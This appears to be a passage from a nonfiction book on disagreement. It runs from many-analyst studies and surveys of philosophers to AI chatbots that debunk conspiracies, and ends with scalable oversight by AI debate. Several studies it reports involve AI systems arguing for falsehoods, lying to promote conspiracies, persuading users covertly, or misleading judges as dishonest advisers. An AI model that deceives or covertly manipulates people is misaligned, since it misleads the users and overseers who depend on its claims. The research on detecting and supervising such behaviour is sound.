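Even a perfectly representative sample leaves out nearly everybody, and the philosopher Cristina Lafont asks why the rest of the public should feel represented by the result. The more the participants change their minds, the more their conclusions will differ from what everyone else thinks. News coverage could spread the results, but people who accept a conclusion on authority often can't explain it to anyone else, as Claidière and colleagues found with the puzzle about Paul and Linda. The Dallas controls hardly changed their views over the same period, so there is no sign that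 the event influenced people who stayed at home.

Fishkin and his colleagues would therefore like many more people to deliberate for themselves. Their software can in theory handle any number of groups, which removes much of the cost of hotels and moderators. But people would still have to be willing to take part, as Diamond points out, and those least interested in hearing the other side may be the least likely to sign up. If the effects faded as they did after Dallas, people would also have to deliberate again every year or so.

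## Many research teams, one data set: why experts go on disagreeing

The voters in the deliberative polls had only a weekend to learn about the policies, so it isn't surprising that they still disagreed. Researchers have years of training and can check one another's calculations. If they disagree only because they have seen different evidence, they should agree once they all have the same data. Several large projects have tested this by giving many research teams the same question and data set. The teams work separately and then compare answers.

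### Skin tone and red cards

The best-known of these many-analyst studies is about football. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. A red card sends a player off for the rest of the match. Referees often have to guess whether a foul was deliberate, so prejudice can influence their decisions.

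The 61 analysts included psychologists, economists and statisticians. They all received the same data on 2,053 men who played in the top English, French, German and Spanish leagues in 2012–13, including the players' career encounters with 3,147 referees. Two people who didn't know the purpose of the study had rated the players' skin tone from photographs.

The organisers compared the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means skin tone makes no difference. The median estimate was 1.31, meaning the odds of a red card are 31% higher for a player with very dark skin than for one with very light skin. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, nine did not, and no team found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

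Most of the teams were closer together than this range makes them look. Nineteen of the 29 estimates were between 1.2 and 1.5, and the two highest were extremely imprecise. The team that estimated 2.93 could not rule out anything from 0.11 to 78.66.

But teams could agree on an estimate and still disagree about what it showed. Two teams estimated the ratio at 1.28. One gave a margin of error from 1.04 to 1.57, so it reported an effect. The other used a different statistical model and gave a margin from 0.77 to 2.13, which includes the possibility of no effect.

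The teams had several chances to correct one another. Each first received comments on its methods from about five other teams, who had not seen its results, and could then change its analysis. Silberzahn and colleagues note that this should, if anything, have brought the teams closer together. After the final reports, the teams discussed everyone's results by email.

During that discussion, one team leader discovered that some teams may have found no significant effect because they had controlled for a player's club and league. The records showed only his club and league when the company collected the data, but he might have received a red card years earlier in another country. The organisers asked the ten teams concerned to rerun their analyses without these variables and let each choose which version to keep. The published spread of results is the disagreement that remained after the discussion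 and these reruns.

Incompetence doesn't explain the disagreement either. Of the nine teams with the strongest statistical backgrounds, 78% found a significant effect, compared with 68% of the others, and the nine teams' estimates were about as scattered as the rest. Specialists in each method also checked the analyses for seven possible flaws, and their confidence in an analysis was almost uncorrelated with the size of its estimated effect.

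The team leaders' initial beliefs did not significantly predict their results, but their later beliefs tended to follow the results. Their beliefs also converged. The standard deviation of their answers on a five-point scale fell from 1.20 before the group discussion to 0.70 after it. At the end, 78% of the analysts agreed that the data showed a positive relationship whose cause was unknown.

So the analysts came to agree more about the conclusion, although their estimates remained scattered. This was reasonable, because each could now consider 28 other analyses and see how much a result depended on the analyst's choices.

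### How a control variable can reverse the answer

The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, the other characteristics an analyst holds constant to compare like with like. An invented example shows how much one such choice can matter.

| | Players with dark skin | Players with light skin |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders | 64 red cards in 8,000 appearances (0.8%) | 20 in 2,000 (1.0%) |
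| Attackers | 4 in 2,000 (0.2%) | 24 in 8,000 (0.3%) |
| All players | 68 in 10,000 (0.68%) | 44 in 10,000 (0.44%) |

An analyst who looks only at the totals will conclude that players with dark skin get more red cards. One who controls for position, comparing defenders with defenders and attackers with attackers, will conclude that they get fewer. Both have done the arithmetic correctly. Players with dark skin get more red cards in total because most of them, in this example, are defenders, and defenders get more red cards.

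Controlling for position makes sense if the question is whether referees treat similar players differently. But if coaches put players with dark skin in defence because of a stereotype, position is one of the ways skin colour leads to red cards, and an analyst who controls for it will miss part of the effect. The choice depends on an assumption about how the world works, like the auxiliary assumptions behind the predictions about consciousness. In the real study, 20 teams controlled for position and nine did not.

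### Whether the question was too vague

The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl argue that the teams disagreed largely because the organisers had asked a vague question. They found at least four interpretations of it in the teams' reports. Some teams simply compared how often the two groups received red cards. Most looked for discrimination, so they tried to compare players who were otherwise alike. Others looked for whatever best predicted red cards, or tried unusual methods to see what they would find.

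Auspurg and Brüderl then reanalysed the data with discrimination as the only question. They ran 486 versions of the analysis, using every combination of the controls and definitions they considered reasonable. The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the original figure, but the standard deviation was only 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the 29 teams.

The contrast is smaller than it looks. Without the two most extreme estimates, the teams' standard deviation would have been about 0.18. Auspurg and Brüderl also decided themselves which choices were reasonable, and a computer running variations on one analysis doesn't make the various mistakes that 29 teams can make. A better comparison is with the ten teams that Auspurg and Brüderl were certain had looked for discrimination. Those teams' estimates had a standard deviation of 0.10, which suggests that a clearer question would have removed much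 of the disagreement but not all of it.

Even perfect agreement among the teams would not have shown that referees were biased. The data did not include the minutes each player spent on the pitch, for example, and someone who plays longer has more time to commit a foul. Auspurg and Brüderl calculated that a fairly small unmeasured difference of this kind could make the effect statistically insignificant, and they doubt that the effect reflects discrimination. If they are right, hundreds of analyses could agree closely and still all be misleading for the same reason.

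They don't reject many-analyst studies, however. Quantitative Social Research's *New Publication* describes a later paper in which they recommend better ways to run them.

### Immigration and support for the welfare state

*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke, 2022) describes a larger project on a more politically charged question. In it, 161 researchers in 73 teams used survey data from many countries to test whether more immigration reduces public support for government social policies. According to Breznau, their estimates ranged from large negative to large positive effects, so the teams disagreed about the direction of the effect as well as its size.

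The organisers recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work and tried to predict the results from them. Breznau and colleagues report that over 95% of the variance remained unexplained. The results weren't necessarily random, since a decision may matter only in combination with others, or affect the result through a line of code that nobody thought to record.

It is less clear whether the researchers' politics mattered. In an earlier version of the abstract, Breznau and colleagues say that expertise and prior beliefs "barely predicted" the outcomes. But other researchers cite a later paper by George Borjas and Breznau, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, as evidence that political orientation affects findings. Both could be true, since a bias can shift one political camp's average result while explaining little of the variation among individual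 teams.

### Which step made economists agree

Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, had 146 teams do the same task three times, with less freedom each time, to find out where such differences come from. The teams estimated how much eligibility for Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) changed the chance that a Mexican-born person worked full time. DACA, a US programme that began in 2012, allowed some undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children to work legally.

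In the first round, the organisers gave the teams the question, the source of the data and little other guidance. In the second, they also told the teams exactly which people to count as eligible and whom to compare them with. In the third, they provided a cleaned data set, with the right people already selected and the variables prepared.

| Round | Width of the middle half of estimates | Width of the middle half of sample sizes |
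|---|---|---|
| 1. Few restrictions | 3.1 percentage points | 295,187 people |
| 2. Groups specified | 4.0 percentage points | 29,144 people |
| 3. Data already cleaned | 2.4 percentage points | Almost zero |

(The widths for the estimates give more weight to precise results.)

The cleaned data reduced the disagreement. The more precise instructions in the second round made the sample sizes much more alike, but the estimates spread out slightly. This counts against the idea that a vague question is the main problem, although it wasn't a real test, because fewer than a third of the teams selected exactly the people they were supposed to.

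Some of the errors were tiny. The instructions limited eligibility to people who had arrived before their 16th birthday, but some teams included those who had arrived at 16. A few teams that should have included military veterans included non-veterans instead, probably because they misread a code in the survey. The teams that followed the definition exactly tended to get larger estimates, closer to those most teams got in the third round. A precise question therefore helps only if researchers also code it correctly.

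Several things that reviewers usually worry about mattered less. The teams submitted 333 different sets of control variables in 435 analyses, but neither the choice of controls nor the researchers' experience had much effect on the estimates. The organisers randomly assigned two thirds of the teams to review one another's work in pairs, but the reviews had no consistent effect on the results. Revision was optional and most teams didn't revise, so a journal that insists on changes might have more influence.

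The improvement in the third round also has limits. The overall variance did not fall significantly, probably because variance is sensitive to extreme results and a few teams still reported effects ranging from minus 81 to plus 65 percentage points. The rounds always came in the same order, so some of the improvement could be due to practice. The median estimate also rose, from 3.0 percentage points in the first round to 5.0 in the third. If the organisers had made a mistake in cleaning the data, every team would have inherited it. Huntington-Klein and Portner acknowledge a similar danger, that common standards could lead researchers to agree on a wrong answer.

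In all three projects the organisers chose the question, and they may have chosen unusually contentious ones. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) was designed to avoid this problem. It took a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018, and at least five analysts independently reanalysed one claim from each. Other researchers judged whether the new analyses were statistically appropriate. A single question about football can show that findings sometimes depend on the analyst, but it takes a sample like this to show how often they do.

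### When a leading scientist dies

The economists in the DACA project had little reason to defend a particular answer. The organisers offered payment and authorship to those who finished, whatever they found, and a team's estimate in one round barely predicted its estimate in the next. Experts can therefore disagree even when their careers don't depend on the answer. But in ordinary research a scientist's reputation may rest on one theory for decades, which could make a disagreement last much longer.

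The physicist Max Planck thought a new scientific truth wins because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still active in research. Half of them died at 61 or younger.

The economists used software that groups articles by content to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked. They compared each with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. Publication trends were similar in both sets before the deaths, so a later difference probably resulted from the scientist's death.

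After a star scientist died, former collaborators published less in the subfield and other scientists published more. In an earlier working paper, Azoulay and colleagues put the average increase among non-collaborators at 8.6%. The newcomers were mostly from other fields, not the star's competitors. They drew on different earlier research, and their articles were unusually likely to be highly cited.

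Azoulay and colleagues found little evidence that stars had been using their power over grants and journals to keep rivals out. Hardly any of the stars sat on the committees that review grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of this research. The economists think outsiders were instead reluctant to challenge a leading figure, which fits the finding that most of the newcomers entered fields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist. After a star's death, however, former collaborators did seem able to keep newcomers out if they controlled funding or journals, or if the field was close-knit.

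In the abstract of their working paper, Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars "tend to hold on to their exalted position a bit too long". Their data support this as a claim about who publishes in a field, but the economists didn't measure anyone's beliefs. A newcomer may bring a new technique without disagreeing with the star, and a highly cited article may be wrong. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier studies found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories.

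The results suggest that a field can look more united than it is. If people who would approach a problem differently stay out of the field while its star researcher is alive, readers of its journals will see agreement that did not come from argument. When these newcomers arrive, the balance of opinion can change even if nobody changes their mind.

### Philosophers and the lack of outside checks

Unlike biologists, philosophers mostly can't run another experiment when they disagree, so their discipline shows what happens to disagreements when there are few outside checks. David Bourget and David Chalmers have surveyed philosophers twice for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research. In 2009 they polled philosophers at 99 leading departments, and 931 answered. In 2020 they polled a much larger group, and 1,785 answered.

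| Accepted or leaned towards | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Free will is compatible with determinism | 59% | 59% |
| People have free will, and it is incompatible with determinism | 14% | 19% |
| There is no free will | 12% | 11% |
| Atheism | 73% | 67% |
| Theism | 15% | 19% |

(Determinism is the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens.)

Philosophers were no closer to agreement on either question after eleven more years of argument. The small changes may only reflect the wider range of departments in the second survey. The totals also don't show how many individual philosophers changed their minds, because equal numbers switching in opposite directions would leave the totals the same.

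Vague questions could explain some of this disagreement, since two philosophers may mean different things by "free will". Different standards of evidence probably matter more. One philosopher treats a strong intuition about a thought experiment as a reason to reject a theory, while another treats it as a prejudice to explain away. They have no way to test which approach leads to the truth more often.

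The football analysts had a milder form of the same problem. They received plenty of comments from colleagues, but nobody could tell them the true effect of skin tone, so they never learned which of their choices brought them closer to it. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, which probably helps explain why their probabilities are so accurate.

Organisers of many-analyst studies could supply some of this missing feedback by creating an artificial data set with an effect of known size and asking the teams to estimate it before they turn to the real data. The teams would then learn which methods had found the right answer. They would still have to decide whether the real data were similar enough to the artificial data for the same methods to work. Rivals could settle that together beforehand, as Latham and Erez did with their experiments on goals.

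## Conspiracy believers in conversation with a chatbot

A conspiracy theory explains an important event as a secret plot by powerful people. One such theory, that the Moon landings were a hoax, can be checked against plenty of outside facts, whereas philosophers have few to settle their disputes. Yet many psychologists concluded that believers hardly respond to evidence. On this view, conspiracy theories satisfy a need for certainty or control. Believers can also treat any evidence against the plot as part of it.

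Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected a simpler reason. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and each relies on different evidence, so a friend who argues with them seldom has the right facts ready, but a large language model might have them.

### The first experiments

In two experiments, American adults described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only participants whose rating was at least 50.

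Some of these believers then had a three-round conversation with the model, which had been given their reasons and told to talk them out of the theory. The conversation took 8.4 minutes on average. The control group had a similar conversation about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points in the second. The average believer lost about a fifth of their initial confidence. The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change since the end of the conversation. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview, although that estimate is imprecise.

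A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims from a sample of the AI's conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants (1.2%) had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. Their belief in it did not fall significantly, which is encouraging, but there were too few of them to show much.

In 2026 the journal Science published an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* summarises it. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, which reduced the main sample from 2,190 people to 2,044. The average fall is still about 20% and still lasts two months. The more detailed figures above come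 from the original analysis.

### The backfire effect

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a "backfire effect", in which correcting a falsehood makes people believe it more strongly, among conservatives who read a correction of the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later looked for the effect on 52 issues, with over 10,000 participants, and found almost no sign of it. Nyhan has since told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students reproduced the chatbot results in two experiments.

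A correction that doesn't backfire may still have little effect. A meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín estimated the average effect of correcting misinformation about science at 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues dispute that conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025).

The chatbot's effects were much larger, at 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, but this comparison overstates the difference. Everyone in the chatbot experiments started in the upper half of the scale, so their initial ratings were close together. That made the standard deviation small, and so a given change counts as more standard deviations.

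### Which ingredient did the work

The conversations combined facts, politeness, long answers and a machine that people might consider neutral. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two more experiments, with 2,193 people in all, changing one feature at a time to find out which mattered.

| Version | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
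| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its answers short | 13.8 |
| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |
| **Experiment 2** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One message answering the participant's reasons | 11.8 |
| Conversation on an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

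In the first experiment, only removing the facts and arguments made a clear difference. Without them, the AI still said that the theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11. Some of the remaining 3.8-point drop in belief may not be due to persuasion, since belief also fell by 1.4 points among people in the second experiment who chatted about something else.

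The other features may still matter somewhat. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the whole effect, so it could easily have missed a smaller contribution from a feature such as apparent neutrality. The instruction to avoid facts also removed several things at once, including sources and logical objections, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

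No version removed the tailoring, either. The single message in the second experiment kept an estimated 79% of the effect, but it also responded to the participant's own reasons. In the nearest test, which was on political attitudes, Argyle and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that tailored or interactive AI messages did much better than one generic message. That may not hold for conspiracy theories, because their believers cite such varied evidence. Researchers could test this by showing each believer a message written for someone else who holds the same theory.

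In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) presented a chatbot to some of their 955 participants as an AI and to others as an "expert". The two groups changed their beliefs by about the same amount. Only 45% of the "expert" group clearly believed their partner was human, and 21% suspected an AI, but excluding the suspicious participants did not change the result.

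Other studies suggest that what people believe about the messenger has a small effect on how persuasive it is, though they disagree about the direction. In experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) found that people who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande et al., 2026) concludes that chatbots succeed "despite being perceived as AI". *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing an AI's intention to persuade made it less persuasive on British policy issues. *Just the Facts* found no clear effect of such a warning, but its estimate was in the same direction, and the experiment was too small to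 rule out a modest effect.

### Beliefs, attitudes and votes

Someone can give up a false belief and keep the attitude that went with it. Suppose Martin believes that the mayor secretly sold the town park to her brother-in-law. A chatbot shows him the land register, which lists the town as the owner, and he stops believing the rumour. But he still dislikes the mayor for closing the library, and he votes against her as he had planned. He may even have believed the rumour because he disliked her, in which case correcting it doesn't address the reason for his dislike.

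Attitudes sometimes change along with beliefs. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, studied 1,224 Americans who endorsed such a theory. A conversation with an AI that argued against the theory reduced their belief in it, and those who began with an unfavourable view of Jews came to see them more favourably. In the original experiments, people became more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory. Their intention to join protests in support of it did not fall significantly, but it was already low.

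None of these experiments tested whether correcting a false belief changes a vote. Chatbots can shift support for a candidate by arguing for that candidate directly. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes American trials in which a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. Someone arguing for a candidate can bring up taxes, health care and character, so the argument can work even if no single false claim decided the vote.

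### When the AI argues for something false

If people changed their minds only in response to sound arguments, it should be much harder for an AI to promote a conspiracy theory than to refute one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They had 3,996 Americans each discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. They told the AI to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie.

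The AI could substantially raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards. But arguments against a theory produced more of the very large changes in belief, and a later correction could reverse the increase in belief. Telling the AI to use only accurate information also made it far worse at promoting conspiracies.

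People who had solved the puzzle about Paul and Linda could check each step of an argument, so bad arguments did not fool them. But few people can check a claim about how hot the steel in the World Trade Center became. Most people have to judge whether it sounds right, and an invented figure can sound as plausible as a real one.

A similar problem appears in ordinary political argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, could persuade members of the public by text. The debaters chose the ten British policy positions, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points relative to people who had an unrelated chat, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further.

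Speed seems to explain most of the difference. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI and studied its answers. The limit also cut the checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12.

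Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Across the different groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false. These are correlations, so they don't prove that adding a false claim makes an argument more persuasive, but there is no sign in them that people were filtering out false claims.

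In *Just the Facts*, shorter answers worked at least as well as standard ones, which seems to conflict with the importance of quantity. But the shorter answers still contained about 18 claims per conversation, compared with 26 in the standard version. A believer with two or three specific reasons may need only the facts that answer them, while someone with a general opinion about a policy could be moved by any of a dozen considerations.

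Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is sound, but it does little to help a listener who has no time to inspect 37 claims.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to have a conversation about one subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

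Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. The single open conversation moved it by 21.

This doesn't show that secrecy weakens an argument, because the two treatments also differed in how much argument people received. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails may rarely mention economic policy, and can change the subject when it comes up. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, since a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. The same limit applies to debunking. The 2024 experiments measured the effect of a good reply to believers' reasons, but the most committed believers may never ask a chatbot for one.

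### What a change of mind shows

Conversations with a chatbot weakened conspiracy beliefs more than many psychologists expected, but most people did not abandon them. In *Just the Facts*, between 17% and 23% of those who started on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side after a standard conversation. The average participant finished at 66 to 70 out of 100, still thinking that the theory was probably true. Boissin and colleagues also tried to correct beliefs that experts reject but that involve no conspiracy, such as pseudoscientific claims. These fell by 5 points, compared with 10 for conspiracy beliefs.

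Political opinions can move just as far in a single conversation, but the change seems less durable. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study of British political issues, found that only 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. Political effects may fade faster because people keep hearing arguments about taxes and immigration, as the Dallas voters did when they went home, but seldom hear a new one about the Moon landings. The studies used different models and follow-up periods, so this comparison is rough.

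People's own explanations are a poor guide to whether an argument deserved to succeed. Participants in *Just the Facts* who had changed their minds mostly credited the AI's facts and logic. But in Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 50 specialists in working out causes from data analysed a data set with an AI agent. For each of four decisions, the agent made the best honest case for one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. The specialists followed it 86% of the time. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. They would probably have given equally good reasons for many of the opposite choices if the coin had landed the other way.

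The main reasons to think the conspiracy believers moved towards the truth are the independent evidence against most of their theories and the fact-checker's verdict on the AI's claims. The size of the change is only weak evidence of this, because an AI instructed to promote conspiracy theories also changed people's minds.

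## Human judges and arguments made by AI

The fact-checker who rated the chatbot's claims about conspiracy theories could compare them with outside evidence, but the overseer of an advanced AI system may have much less evidence to use. If the system recommends a drug because of a calculation that no human can follow, the overseer still has to decide whether to trust it, and may have little to go on except the system's own explanation. Scalable oversight is research on how to make such decisions well.

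Common training methods can make the problem worse. People rate an AI's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the raters can't tell a true answer from one that only sounds true, the AI learns to sound truthful.

### A debate between two AIs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having one AI look for flaws in another's answer. The two AIs each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner.

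In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One AI suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. The first AI objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the first AI has no answer, Bali wins. The judge had not thought of the passport, but could easily follow the argument once the first AI raised it.

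The proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw that the judge can recognise. If the assumption holds, an AI trained to win will learn to tell the truth.

In some cases, the judge can settle a debate by checking one small claim. Suppose an AI claims that there are 169 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but has no time to test a thousand. The AI must say how many primes are in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. Its opponent identifies a wrong count, and the AI splits that half in two and gives a count for each part. After about ten rounds they disagree about one number, which the judge can test. For a range of a billion numbers, they would need about 30 rounds.

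Irving and colleagues also tried the idea on pictures of handwritten digits, with a computer program as the judge that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were random, the program identified 59% of the digits. When an honest player and a lying player took turns choosing them, the honest player won 89% of the time if the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. If the liar could switch, this fell to 74%.

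Unlike a pixel, which shows its own colour, a sentence can be false. Irving and colleagues worried that a judge who already believed a false statement might reject every argument against it.

### Why the judges need testing

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that part of this problem is about people, so researchers should study it with experiments on people. They expected debate to amplify the judge's strengths and weaknesses. Judges who give up a bias when somebody points it out may reach better conclusions than they could alone, but judges who enjoy hearing their bias confirmed may do worse, because the debaters will learn to confirm it.

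AI systems in 2019 could not yet argue well, so Irving and Askell suggested that people play the debaters. They wanted questions whose answers the experimenters knew but the judges did not, with plausible wrong answers and at least some facts that a judge could check. The debaters also had to be good at lying, since honest debaters might otherwise win only because their opponents lied badly.

Small procedural details can decide the result. In one informal trial, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the lay judge believed the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert hadn't noticed. In the next trial, a judge could ask questions throughout.

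### The first experiments on hidden texts

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran a larger test with 19 people, including 12 student debaters from New York University. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Both could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered their score.

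For comparison, other judges talked to a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Researchers call this consultancy. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter.

The two methods also failed in different ways. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater might have found. In 52% of the mistaken consultations, the adviser kept the relevant evidence obscure, which a more skilful adviser would probably do more often. This suggests that debate should improve as AI systems get better at arguing, while a single adviser becomes more dangerous. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, there was no difference between the methods.

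In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models of different strengths argue about texts hidden from the judges. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges in that study agreed more often with stronger advisers and so became less accurate. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports in its review of earlier work that making debaters more persuasive helped the judges.

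Debate is unusually well suited to questions about a text hidden from the judge, because a genuine quotation can settle a point. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a much wider range of tasks, with weaker AI models as the judges. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, when the debaters had no hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

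### Judges who already have an opinion

Many people have prior opinions about COVID-19, while few do about the plot of an obscure science fiction story. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics as judges. They assessed specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the single adviser, and could cite scientific sources.

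Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, and recruited judges so that about half started with a false general belief. One judge might think, for example, that supersonic airliners never existed, and then have to judge a claim about 1970s American policy on them. The five experiments had 507 participants in total. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote three short statements.

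| Judges' accuracy | Before single adviser | After single adviser | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, all judges | 51.3% | 48.8% | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Debate clearly beat the single adviser among the mainstream judges, mainly because a lone adviser arguing for a falsehood often succeeded. When a judge of either kind began with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, the judge gave it up in about half of the sessions. Similarly, the AI in the conspiracy experiments could argue people into false beliefs as well as out of them.

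Among the sceptics, debate ended only 4.7 points ahead of the adviser, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sceptics also started with nearly as many right answers as the mainstream judges, so their general outlook can't have misled them much about these particular claims. The study is therefore weaker evidence than it seems on whether debate can correct a deeply held false belief.

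Carro and colleagues tested that more directly and found a 16-point gain in accuracy, but more than half of it could have come from confusion. Each judge chose between two statements, so random guessing would have scored 50%. If the debates had only confused judges until they picked at random, accuracy would still have risen from 41% to 50%. The judges with a single adviser started at 51%, so they could not have improved this way. The debate group's final score of 57.6% is also close enough to 50% that, with only about 90 judges in that group, the difference could be luck.

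Accuracy improved more clearly when Carro and colleagues grouped the judges' individual answers and let the majority decide, rising from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% after them. Giving confident judges more weight raised the final figure to 65.3%. But accuracy hardly changed when judges discussed a debate afterwards (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it). Discussion had helped far more with the four cards, where the right answer is highly demonstrable.

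The judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. Among individual judges who had read a debate about the claim, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who were at least 85% confident. An overseer could accept only the confident verdicts, but would then need another way to settle nearly three quarters of the questions.

### When the adviser is usually right

In all these comparisons, the single adviser was wrong half the time. That is a useful worst case, but people who use a good AI system know that it is usually right and can just accept its answers. An oversight method is worth using only if it makes people's judgments more accurate than accepting those answers would.

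Recchia and colleagues tested whether people could do so. They gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Each person answered four questions, and the AI's direct answer was right on exactly three. The participants knew that the AI was right most of the time and could question it for as long as they liked.

The judges were right 71% of the time after questioning the AI, but would have scored 75% by copying its answers. If an AI gets 75 of 100 questions right, for example, a careful judge could score 71 by catching 10 of its 25 mistakes but rejecting 14 of its correct answers. Outscoring the AI gets harder as it improves. If it is right 99 times in 100, a judge who wrongly rejects even one correct answer can't do better than the AI alone.

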